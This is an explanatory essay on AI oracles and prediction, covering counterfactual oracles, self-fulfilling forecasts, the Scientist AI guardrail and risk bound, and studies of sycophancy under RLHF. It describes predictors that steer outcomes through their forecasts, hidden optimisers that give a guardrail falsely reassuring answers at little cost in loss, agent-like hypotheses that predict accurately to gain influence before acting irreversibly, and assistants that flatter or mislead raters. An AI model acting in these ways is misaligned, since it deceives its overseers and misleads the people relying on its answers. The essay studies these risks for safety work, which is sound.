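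A short list does little against self-fulfilling answers, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They consider the worst questions to be those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. In the bank example, a whole percentage from 0 to 100 takes less than 7 bits, but that is enough for an oracle to declare a run certain and very probably cause one. Limiting the length of answers protects people from elaborate persuasion, but a trusted forecaster may not need persuasion to change what people do.

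### Erasing the answer only in the model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposed a version that never withholds an answer. The oracle uses what it learns about the real world to build an imaginary one in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events there, then displays that answer on a real screen.

Officials get every forecast, so the records never show how people behave in front of a blank screen, which the oracle now has to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design supplied those observations by actually erasing some answers. Holtman suggests using records from times when people received an answer to some other question. If the ministry asked about measles last March, the answer contained nothing about influenza, so for influenza the screen was blank. This works only if such months are otherwise similar to the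 months in which the ministry asks about influenza. If officials ask about influenza mainly when they are worried, the blank months will be the mild ones and the oracle will forecast too few cases. Holtman also repeats the warning about second oracles, since people in the imaginary world might consult one when their screen stays blank.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the erasure part of the question. An operator asks its proposed Scientist AI how likely an event is, assuming that the answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. The paper acknowledges that if this assumption flatly contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any number would be as valid as any other. As a safeguard, a second copy of the system estimates whether showing people the answer could do harm. The second copy can't alter the first copy's answer.

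### People do read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the main drawback of all these versions in a small experiment. They trained a neural network, as a counterfactual oracle, to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

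Suppose that publishing a forecast makes a company earn 0.7 times what it would have earned if nobody had seen the forecast, plus 0.6 times the forecast itself. If the company would have earned 6 and the oracle announces 6, it earns 7.8. The only forecast that would come true is 10.5. If the oracle always announces what companies would earn if nobody saw its forecasts, investors who rely on it will find every profitable company doing 30 per cent better than forecast.

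The bank example gives a similar result. Suppose the chance of a run is 30 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing. A counterfactual oracle announces 30 per cent, which calms depositors somewhat, and under the reaction function from Oesterheld and colleagues the true chance falls to 24.6 per cent. Announcing 24.6 per cent would also be inaccurate, because the chance would then fall to 19.5 per cent.

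The oracle trained for accuracy on the answers people read did best by declaring a bank run certain, which raised the chance of one to 94.6 per cent. Its forecast and the counterfactual oracle's were both wrong by 5.4 points. But the bank probably survives the counterfactual oracle's forecast, whereas it almost certainly fails after the other, because that oracle chose its answer to bring about a predictable outcome. The counterfactual oracle influences events without steering them, but its influence can still be harmful. If the chance of a run with no announcement were 70 per cent, announcing that figure would raise it to nearly 72.

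A 2026 preprint (a paper posted before peer review) objects that these designs answer the wrong question, because people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answer. On this view, influence is not a defect, and an oracle should be able to answer questions about the world in which people have heard from it. A counterfactual oracle has to leave such questions unanswered.

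The objection is right about some of a ministry's questions. Suppose the chance of a severe season is 96 per cent if nobody hears a forecast, and each 10-point increase in the announced figure lowers that chance by 2 points because people take precautions. If a counterfactual oracle announces 96 per cent, the true chance falls to about 77. The official who orders hospital beds needs a forecast of the season that will happen, so 96 per cent is much too high. Only a forecast of 80 per cent would still be correct after it was announced.

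The minister deciding whether to warn the public needs the other number, 96 per cent, because it describes what will happen if she says nothing. Holtman similarly notes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks hope its predictions will be self-defeating. A warning based on the world in which the answer is not read is useful even though it turns out wrong, as long as the people who receive it know which world it describes. If the oracle prints only "96 per cent", the bed planner and the minister will probably both take it as a forecast of the season ahead.

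### Reporting a set fixed by a rule

An oracle that describes the world in which people read its answer may have several correct answers to choose from, as with the bank's 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The preprint treats this choice as the main danger, because an oracle could learn to exploit whatever method it uses to choose. It therefore proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities determined in advance by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice.

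The paper's example is a startup founder whose chance of success depends on the oracle's forecast. If the oracle gives no forecast, the chance is 40 per cent. A single figure of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would come true if announced. The 80 is unstable, like the bank's 60, so repeated forecasts drift away from it. When the oracle announces a set of figures, the founder reacts to the middle of its range, but a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40 per cent.

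The reaction function now has to cover sets. Write f(C) for the true probability once the oracle has announced the set C. If C is empty, the oracle has said nothing, so f gives the baseline of 40 per cent. A set is strongly self-consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Announcing any part of the set, including the empty part, leads to a true probability that is in the set.
- Every probability in the set results from announcing some part of it.

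The set containing only 10 per cent fails the first condition, because saying nothing leads to 40 per cent. If announcements make no difference, the only strongly self-consistent set contains just the ordinary forecast.

A smallest set of this kind always exists. If we call a set sealed when it meets the first condition, the smallest set is the overlap of all sealed sets, meaning the numbers they all contain. There is at least one sealed set, because the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent is sealed. Any part of the overlap is also part of every sealed set, so announcing it leads to a probability that lies in all of them, and therefore in the overlap. This makes the overlap sealed. It also meets the second condition. If some of its numbers never resulted from announcing a part of it, removing them would leave a smaller sealed set, which is impossible because every sealed set contains the whole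 overlap. This is an instance of a theorem by the mathematicians Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, and the preprint calls the result the least fixed point.

One can also build the set from below, starting with the result of saying nothing, which is 40 per cent in the founder's case. Announcing 40 gives about 31. Announcing 31 alone then gives about 23, and announcing both 31 and 40 gives about 27. Each round keeps the earlier numbers and adds the results of announcing their subsets. On a fine grid, this produces everything from 10 to about 26 per cent, plus scattered points up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 because the process starts at 40, below the unstable point, and moves down.

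Unlike the proof that a single accurate forecast exists, this argument doesn't need smooth reactions. It therefore covers the earlier school example, in which no single figure could be right. If schools stay open when the oracle says nothing, the set {20, 80} is strongly self-consistent, since every announcement from it leads to a chance of either 20 per cent (schools closed) or 80 per cent (schools open). The construction also works for questions with three or more outcomes.

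A forecast of "10 to 26 per cent, plus some scattered points" is hard to read, so the preprint also gives a version that permits only unbroken intervals. This version assumes that a higher announced figure never lowers the true chance, that reactions are smooth, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. The answer is then the interval from the baseline to the figure an ordinary oracle would settle on if people kept announcing its latest forecast and asking again. For the bank with a 30 per cent baseline, that is 10 to 30 per cent. If depositors react to the middle of that range, the true chance of a run is about 16 per cent, which lies inside it.

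### Does so wide an answer still help?

How useful a range is depends on the probability at which the reader would act. A regulator who would rescue the bank only if the chance of a run exceeded 50 per cent can read "10 to 30" and leave the bank alone. One who would step in at 20 per cent learns almost nothing from it. In the school example, a conditional forecast serves the minister better, because it also gives the figures 20 and 80 but shows which one applies if the schools close.

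The founder has more reason to complain. The interval version gives 10 to 40 per cent in this case too, although the founder's unease about wide ranges breaks one of its assumptions. By the example's formula, hearing that range lowers the chance of success to about 22 per cent. The founder would have done better not to ask, and would have done best if the oracle had announced 90 per cent, which would also have been true. The preprint defends omitting 80 and 90 by arguing that somebody who honestly starts from 40 won't reach them. That is a fair description of repeated asking, but a founder who knew about the higher figures might reasonably want to hear one.

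It also offers an even-handed rule, which starts from the baseline together with every single figure that would come true. For the founder this gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent, which is too wide for hardly any decision to depend on. People still have to choose between the two rules, and the choice matters a great deal, but they can make it before they know the question, and others can inspect it. Bengio and colleagues instead let a component outside the predictor choose among such answers, preferring safer ones where appropriate.

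An oracle that misjudged the founder's baseline by two percentage points could give a nearly uninformative forecast instead of a favourable one. If the baseline were 79 per cent, just below the unstable point, the interval would run from 10 to 79, whereas a baseline of 81 would give an interval from 81 to 90.

The rule also requires knowing far more about people's reactions than a single forecast does. In whole percentages, an oracle could announce 101 single figures but 5,151 intervals, and each announcement shows how people react to only one of them. The preprint lists this as an open problem, and its examples are calculations with invented reaction functions, not tests on real readers. Until somebody measures how depositors respond to "10 to 30 per cent", the oracle has to predict those responses. The rule removes its choice among correct answers, but an error in the predicted responses,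 whether accidental or learned, would still move the interval.

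## Will training give the predictor a stake in what its answers bring about?

Most of the designs described so far change an oracle's reward and rely on the trained oracle doing only what that reward favours. Developers can't write that behaviour directly into a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers score well, and many different networks can reach the same score. Some of them may choose answers for their effects even though the developers rewarded only accuracy.

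Researchers often discuss this through the fictional machine in Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). It learns to predict by something like gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers to reduce its errors. An engineer in the story notices that the machine's answer to a question is the same thing as the observation it expects. The probability of an event given that the machine predicts it then becomes the probability of the event given itself, which is always 1, so every prediction looks as if it would come true.

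### Does a predictor have to model itself?

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor need not treat itself as special. It might model a machine called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, much as it models banks and weather stations, without connecting that machine to its own calculations. John_Maxwell called such a predictor "dualist" and thought it would need special code to make the connection. He added that a predictor can't take its answer into account while still working it out.

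Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, disagreed. He argued that training tends to favour simple networks, and that a predictor that had to model itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself, rather than holding the same information twice. John_Maxwell answered that a file-compression program doesn't shrink its own source code to almost nothing just because it "already knows about itself". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers write a compression program by hand, whereas training shapes nearly all of a network's predictive machinery.

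Hubinger's argument applies only if the training data contain enough about the predictor for it to model itself. In 2019, it was a guess that they would. Language models now learn from text that often describes language models, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models recognised that somebody was evaluating them. This makes a permanently dualist predictor less likely, although recognising a test requires much less than planning around one's own answers.

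Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the way developers train the predictor mattered more. If its answers affect the data later used to grade it, training will discard networks whose predictions fail and keep any that happen to find self-fulfilling ones. Finnveden agreed that this behaviour probably wouldn't appear if developers trained the predictor only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. Training an oracle on old influenza records meets the first condition, but if developers retrain it every spring on the season it has just forecast, its forecasts could affect the data used to grade it.

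### A loop with no search in it

Vanessa Kosoy, who also commented on the post, gave a counterexample in which a dualist predictor changes the world anyway. The outcome is either A or B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no influence and predicts each outcome as often as it believes that outcome occurs.

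In a simple version, the machine makes many predictions in each round, and its developers then retrain it on that round's results. If it predicts B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which becomes the new f. Each round therefore removes 1 per cent of the remaining A predictions. A machine that starts by always predicting A changes as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | Share of predictions that are B |
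|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |

Each retraining fits the predictor to the latest record, which contains a few more Bs each time because of its earlier predictions. Those predictions influence the world without steering it, since no step in the process favors B or compares what different predictions would bring about. Making the predictor ignorant of itself doesn't help, because the drift comes from its assumption that its predictions change nothing.

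How fast this happens depends on what the developers do with old data. Kosoy's machine pools every result it has seen, and Kosoy proved that it also ends up always predicting B. It gets there slowly, because each new result only slightly changes an average over many results. After n predictions, the remaining share of A is roughly proportional to n to the power −0.01, so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) times as much data. If predicting A led to B 20 per cent of the time, halving it would take only 32 times as much. The loop is therefore a practical danger where predictions have strong effects or developers train mainly on recent data.

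The drift ends in certainty partly because predictions of B never fail. If 2 per cent of them were followed by A instead, the share of B would settle at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.02), or one third. In either case, the final frequency depends on how people react to predictions, not on what would have happened without them.

People can strengthen the loop by using predictions as advice. Demski, commenting on the dualist post, described someone who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns this pattern when it is retrained, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Demski thought the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone.

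### Beliefs that make themselves true

A predictor can also reach self-fulfilling answers while working out a single forecast. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes a predictor whose only information about some forecasting machine is that the machine's forecasts always come true. The predictor drafts a story of the future in which the machine forecasts a bank run. Because this forecast would change what depositors do, the predictor revises the outcome, then revises the forecast to match. It stops at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcome it would bring about.

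Some common search methods would quickly lead a predictor to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. A predictor might keep a million candidate stories about a supposedly infallible forecasting machine, one for each forecast the machine could make, and drop the implausible ones. Any story in which the machine turns out wrong is implausible, so only the self-fulfilling forecasts survive. This works whether the machine in the story is the predictor itself or somebody else's, and the predictor doesn't have to distinguish the two.

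A commenter on the original post described a more troubling case. A predictor might believe that the metal box on the desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips, when the predictor is in fact that box. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. Low figures make people invest in paper copies, which need paperclips, so the belief implies that the box will give the lowest figure that would come true. The predictor announces that figure because it would be correct. The belief began as an arbitrary guess and became accurate because the predictor held it.

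The same thing could happen in the bank example, where depositors make a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent come true. A predictor that believes the newspaper's machine always prints the highest figure will print 90, and one that believes it always prints the lowest will print 10. Both beliefs pass every test of calibration. Since accuracy doesn't decide between them, the predictor will learn whichever one training happens to favour for other reasons.

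### Where a goal could come from

These mechanisms can all operate even if the predictor has no aims of its own. But training could also produce a network that runs a search internally and scores options by some standard the developers never chose. Researchers call such a network an inner optimiser. Searching is useful for prediction. For example, a network that forecasts chess games does better if it can look for good moves. The danger is that the network might also use the search to choose its own answers.

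Gradient descent offers some protection against the predictor developing such a stake. If part of a network makes today's forecast less accurate in order to make next year easier to predict, and training grades each forecast separately, then training tends to remove that part, because it penalizes today's error without rewarding the part for next year's improvement. Training would favor this behavior only if developers rewarded long-run accuracy, perhaps by accident.

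This protection fails if the network's answers are accurate throughout training. Kosoy described hypotheses inside a predictor that are themselves agents. Such a hypothesis predicts correctly to gain influence and then, when the stakes are high enough, makes one prediction with irreversible effects. Suppose an honest hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and an agent that copies it starts with one in a million. Data can eliminate every other hypothesis, but it can't change the ratio between these two because they make the same predictions, so the agent ends up with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If the predictor draws one hypothesis at random for every answer, there is an even chance that the agent supplies at least one of the first 700 answers.

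Developers who test a predictor only on historical data can't tell which of two rules it has learned. A network trained on past influenza seasons might have learned to report the probability of an outcome, or to give whichever answer will best match what happens. Both rules give the same answers about past seasons, because no answer can change them. The rules differ once a minister acts on the forecast, because the second favours answers that help make themselves come true.

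### Choosing the winner

Developers can also supply the missing incentive by choosing among trained models. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The shift in the title is a change that a learner causes in the data it will later meet. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which gave a larger immediate reward but reduced the reward available at the next step. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the learner should have chosen that action every time.

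The researchers then added an outer procedure that compared several learners at intervals and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some learners began to give up immediate reward for better conditions later. The outer procedure compared total reward over an interval, so it could select for an effect that the inner training ignored. When the researchers rotated learners among several copies of the environment, a learner no longer faced the effects of its own actions, and the learners passed the test.

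These small simulations show that such an incentive can appear, but not how often it does in forecasting systems. A similar incentive arises if a newspaper compares its bank predictors once a year and keeps the most accurate. That selection will favour a predictor that declares runs certain, because the forecast can cause the run, even if the newspaper trained each predictor in complete isolation from depositors.

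### Imitating authors who want something

A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and people write to achieve things. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation along with grammar and facts. It might then answer a question about a bank as an anxious depositor or an ambitious banker would, even if nobody had rewarded it for the effects of its answers.

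*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raises a further worry. People might ask a predictor what some future document will say, such as a brilliant influenza report from 2035, and another AI might write that report. If that AI has aims of its own, an accurate predictor will reproduce what it would write, including anything meant to influence readers, even though the predictor itself has no goal.

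Asking for better work makes the predictor more likely to imitate an AI. Suppose it thinks that AIs will write 20 per cent of influenza reports in 2035, and that half of the AI reports but only one in a hundred human reports will be brilliant. Then 10 per cent of all reports are brilliant and by an AI, while 0.8 per cent are brilliant and by a person. A request for a brilliant report therefore gets an imitation of an AI about 93 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but in general, the further a request goes beyond what people can do, the less likely the predicted author is to be a person. Operators can ask about documents from periods or places without advanced AI, but the work they get will be no better than people would have produced.

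### Recording who said what

The Scientist AI proposal is meant to close most of these routes together, starting with the data. Before training, a preparation step turns every source into statements that are either true or false, and labels each one as a fact or a claim. Factual statements record direct measurements, the outputs of computations or proven results. Everything else is recorded as a claim that a named source made at a certain time. For example, "This syrup shortens influenza" becomes "A pharmacy newsletter wrote in January 2026 that this syrup shortens influenza", which is true whether or not the syrup works.

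The predictor must then explain these records. Whenever a source makes a claim, a component called the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes, and the predictor must give it a probability. Suppose the syrup has a 10 per cent chance of working before anyone reads the newsletter. The newsletter sells advertising, and has a 90 per cent chance of printing the claim if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Printing the claim then raises the chance that the syrup works only to about 14 per cent. If a careful laboratory also reported the effect, and had an 80 per cent chance of doing so if the effect were real and a 5 per cent chance if it were not, the chance would rise to about 73 per cent. A text predictor could do well on the newsletter just by learning to repeat its claims.

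This also deals with Hubinger's imagined report, at least in principle. The operator asks whether a statement about influenza is true, not what a future author will write, so the predictor has no author to imitate. But most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the predictor might learn during training that "X is true" means "X is what people say". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the factual meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many claims by different people in different languages. They describe this as an assumption that developers would need to test, and admit that a network might hold knowledge it never expresses in words.

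The proposal would also require developers to convert the training data and then train a new model on it. The predictor doesn't start from an existing language model because that model's training on raw text would bring in the habits that the preparation step is meant to exclude.

### Treating the answer as an action

Training moves the predictor toward a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from its prior assumptions and a fixed dataset. The dataset ends before anyone receives an answer, so no answer can change the target of the training run that produced the predictor. A bad outcome after a forecast doesn't adjust the predictor that made the forecast.

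The predictor still has to foresee the effects of its answers. The proposal rejects the reasoning of Demski's engineer and treats a released answer as an event in the world, separate from the event it describes. The predictor must be able to say how likely a severe season is if somebody sets the released figure to 80 per cent. Setting the figure differs from learning it, just as closing schools differs from learning that a ministry closed them. Setting the figure to 80 can change who gets vaccinated next week but not who caught influenza last week, so the predictor revises only its beliefs about later events.

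During training, the consequences the predictor imagines must not affect the beliefs they come from. In one suggested method, the predictor first learns explanations from past data and then extends them to the future, and the training program prevents any error in the second step from changing the explanations learned in the first. Without this separation, training might favour a theory of influenza because it leads to convenient forecasts.

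### Training that has no favourite future

Consequence-invariant training is the formal version of this rule. No part of the procedure may reward, rank or select a predictor for what its released answers cause, whether the developers observe those effects, predict them or only hope for them. This includes the training score, the way updates work and the choice among saved versions. The procedure may still penalise the predictor for misjudging a plan's effects.

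Bengio and colleagues illustrate the mathematical definition with a marker that moves one step up or down a number line each turn. If the predictor releases a forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for an upward step, that forecast becomes the actual probability. A predictor could forecast 75 per cent whenever the marker is below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the marker would climb half a step per turn on average, reach +10 after about 20 turns and stay nearby. The predictor would be steering the marker even though every forecast was accurate.

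If nothing in the past favours up or down, a future with the two directions swapped throughout is as likely as the original. A consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers in both, so if it pulls the marker towards +10 from one position, it must pull equally hard towards −10 from the mirrored position. The homing predictor fails this requirement, but a predictor that always pulls the marker back to zero meets it, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition rules out favouring one future over another only when the two are interchangeable under the prior.

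Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the training process, not on every predictor it produces, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. A training process with no favourite would be as likely to produce a predictor that aims for +10 as one that aims for −10, but it could still produce one or the other every time. Arbitrary goals would mostly be harmless on a number line. In the real world, as Bengio and colleagues write in the paper's introduction, self-preservation and power help with almost any goal. Training that is neutral between goals could therefore still favour predictors that threaten human control, so the argument needs some further reason to expect that goals will be rare.

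### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, the software around the predictor, called the scaffold, queries the predictor about whether releasing it would cause harm, which people define in advance. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it does not. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p).

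Suppose the harm is a run on the bank, the chance of a run is 30 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing, and the threshold is 0.5. The three self-fulfilling forecasts about the bank then have these results.

| Forecast released | Chance of a run afterwards | Increase in log-odds over silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 (the chance falls) | Released |
| 60% | 60% | 1.25 | Withheld |
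| 90% | 90% | 3.04 | Withheld |

Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare harms. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 1 to 2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.70, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 50 to 52 per cent increases them by only 0.08 and passes, although it raises the probability of disaster by twice as many percentage points.

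Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each add 0.1, each passes, but together they could raise a 1 per cent risk to more than 99 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and separately assume that an ideal predictor's whole series of answers would stay within an overall limit. They also assume that silence is the cautious choice, but it might do harm if, for example, a ministry is waiting for a warning about a severe season.

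The guardrail chooses answers for their effects, which the predictor must not do. The proposal allows this because auditors can read the guardrail's rule. But the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimates harm in certain cases could get harmful answers past it. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound

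Call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the risk of the chosen harm above the overall limit. The theorem states that at every step of training

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. In each band, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors is dangerous before training, and R_shell is the largest such fraction. C_bad is the upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

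If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, then at most one in 10,000 is dangerous in any band afterwards. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed one in 10,000 either. The only difficulty is justifying the two assumed limits, one in a million and 100.

The bands group predictors by loss because training routinely produces abilities that random networks almost never have, such as forecasting influenza well. Comparing predictors with the same loss removes this effect and leaves the question of whether training favours the dangerous ones among equally accurate predictors. Consequence-invariance is the reason to hope that it doesn't, because nothing in the training score points towards harm.

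The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, slowly harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If a predictor made each error independently with probability 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix makes the idea geometric. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely. On average, 1 per cent of the squared error then falls on the questions that matter. By the paper's formula, the chance that 10 per cent falls there is at most

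exp[−5,000 × (0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.99))],

or about 10⁻³¹⁴.

Errors in real networks aren't independent, and a single flaw can cause thousands of them. A predictor that never learned to recognise gradual manipulation would misjudge the chatbot's conversations with all 100 users for the same reason. If one predictor in a thousand had this flaw, and the flaw were enough to allow the harm, R_shell would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the geometric estimate fails if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss. The tiny numbers therefore illustrate an ideal case and can't be used to estimate R_shell in a trained network.

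Nobody has measured either factor, and the paper says neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to sample in the bands that matter most, because it refers to untrained networks that happen to predict well, and random networks almost never do. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to estimate such rare states. Testers could also train many predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

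### An optimiser inside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue that either a hidden optimiser's aims would show in the Explainer's reasons, which people can read, or it would have to keep giving the guardrail falsely reassuring answers. Those errors would raise its training loss.

Lying could increase the optimiser's loss very little. Suppose safety questions make up 10 per cent of training and the optimiser lies on one in 100,000 of them. It then answers one training question in a million falsely, and its average loss is almost the same as an honest predictor's. Training would hardly select against it, so people's protection would depend on such predictors being rare, which has not been measured.

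The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan spread over many answers harder to carry out, but such a plan might not need memory if the questions contained dates, names or a history of earlier answers. The theorem covers optimisers of any origin, provided C_bad accounts for them. If gradient descent finds networks with an internal search more easily than other networks with the same loss, C_bad could be large even though no training signal refers to consequences.

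### Data that contain the effects of earlier answers

A dataset stays fixed only during one training run. The data for the next run may include everything that has happened since, including what people did after reading the oracle's answers. The paper allows this as long as those events enter the data as ordinary records.

In Kosoy's loop, the drift arose because the machine counted Bs without accounting for the ones its own predictions caused. Scientist AI would record which prediction came before each outcome, so it could learn that predicting B produces B and stop treating the Bs it caused as evidence that B would have happened anyway.

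That doesn't necessarily save A. The scaffold searches for a figure that will still be correct once released. If people react to an announced probability q for B as they reacted to the same mix of predictions, the true chance of B becomes 0.01 + 0.99q, and the only figure that stays correct is 100 per cent. The scaffold would then announce in one step what the crude machine reached after hundreds of rounds. If somebody had listed B as a harm, the guardrail would withhold the answer, because B would be far less likely without it. Otherwise, the system would release the answer, and B would follow.

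### Selection by the market

Competition between companies is another outer procedure like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. The paper forbids developers from choosing among saved versions by how well they did after release. But customers will renew contracts with oracles whose answers served them well, and companies will copy the data sources and settings of the oracles that sold. The paper excludes from its scope cases where somebody has engineered the prior assumptions or data towards an outcome.

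Suppose a company trains 100 predictors separately, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and sells the one that customers like best. The chance that any of the 100 is dangerous is at most one in 10,000, so the chosen one can't be riskier than that. The limit stays the same next year if the company starts again from random networks. But if it builds each year's predictors from the previous year's winner and they inherit its traits, the limit can grow 100-fold every year. By the third year it would reach 100% and guarantee nothing. Training from scratch each year is therefore an important safeguard, though an expensive one.

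Customers may prefer systems that act, as Gwern argued about tools in general. Bengio and colleagues answer that a disinterested predictor can work inside such a system. The scaffold around it can search databases, run simulations or call other programs, and developers can judge a tool call by whether it improves the prediction. They warn that their argument does not cover training the predictor itself on the results of its actions. A company that trained its predictor this way might well sell a better product, and the theorem does not make the safer design more profitable.

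### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper contains definitions, requirements and proofs, but no experiments. Most of its authors work at LawZero, the organisation behind the proposal. The data-preparation step still lacks an algorithm, and the paper leaves the design of complete agents and of systems of interacting predictors to later work.

They do describe tests that developers could run before building the whole system. In one, developers ask a predictor whether a claim is true and, separately, whether people say it is, then check that the two answers differ where they should. In others, developers reword or translate a question and check whether the answer changes. Developers could also train an existing language model further on the converted data and compare it with the original. That would give early evidence about honesty and reasoning, although the model would still retain what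 it had learned from raw text.

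## How does feedback from operators shape the answers?

The Scientist AI proposal forbids rewarding a predictor for how people respond to its released answers. Developers of today's AI assistants use this kind of reward when they show answers to people, record which ones people like, and train the system to produce similar answers. An oracle trained this way could steer the people who rate its answers as well as the events it describes.

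Suppose a minister has announced a vaccination drive and asks the oracle how likely the drive is to keep hospital admissions below 10,000 this winter. The honest answer is 60 per cent, but the minister would prefer 85. Developers can wait until spring and score the answer against what happened, or they can have the minister rate it in a minute. If officials rate 200 answers a week and results take 20 weeks to arrive, training will have used 4,000 ratings before the first result. By then the oracle may have learned to give the answers the minister prefers. The result may not reveal this, since 9,000 admissions would be consistent with both forecasts.

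### From approval to reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it more often produces outputs that earn a high reward. For a language model, RLHF works roughly as follows:

1. Developers train the model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people pick the one they prefer.
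3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It can then score any answer without a person reading it.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 2, people record which answers they prefer, and nobody has to check whether those answers are correct, so the feedback measures approval rather than truth. Step 3 replaces their approval with an automatic approximation of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and what automatic score it gets. Training directly raises only the automatic score.

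Even a slight bias among raters can affect the model's answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used for such training. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But step 4 can amplify even a 56 to 44 preference, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, and will keep pushing it towards agreement unless something else in the score counteracts this.

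### Assistants that give way

Sycophancy means saying what the listener wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested for it in five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had released by 2023. In one test, they asked a factual question and then replied that they didn't think the answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another, tentatively suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

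To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote true and false replies to each. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the mistakes were someone else's and they had no reason to feel flattered.

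The evidence that training on this reward causes sycophancy is more mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds the researchers measured. But a better reward model would have reduced sycophancy further. When the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 of its replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal reward model would have had to pick one about 25 per cent of the time.

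### Evaluators who wanted the truth

A ministry could hire raters with no stake in the minister's plan and pay them for accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested people in roughly this position: 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students, who earned more for correct judgements. The readers saw a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was correct. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

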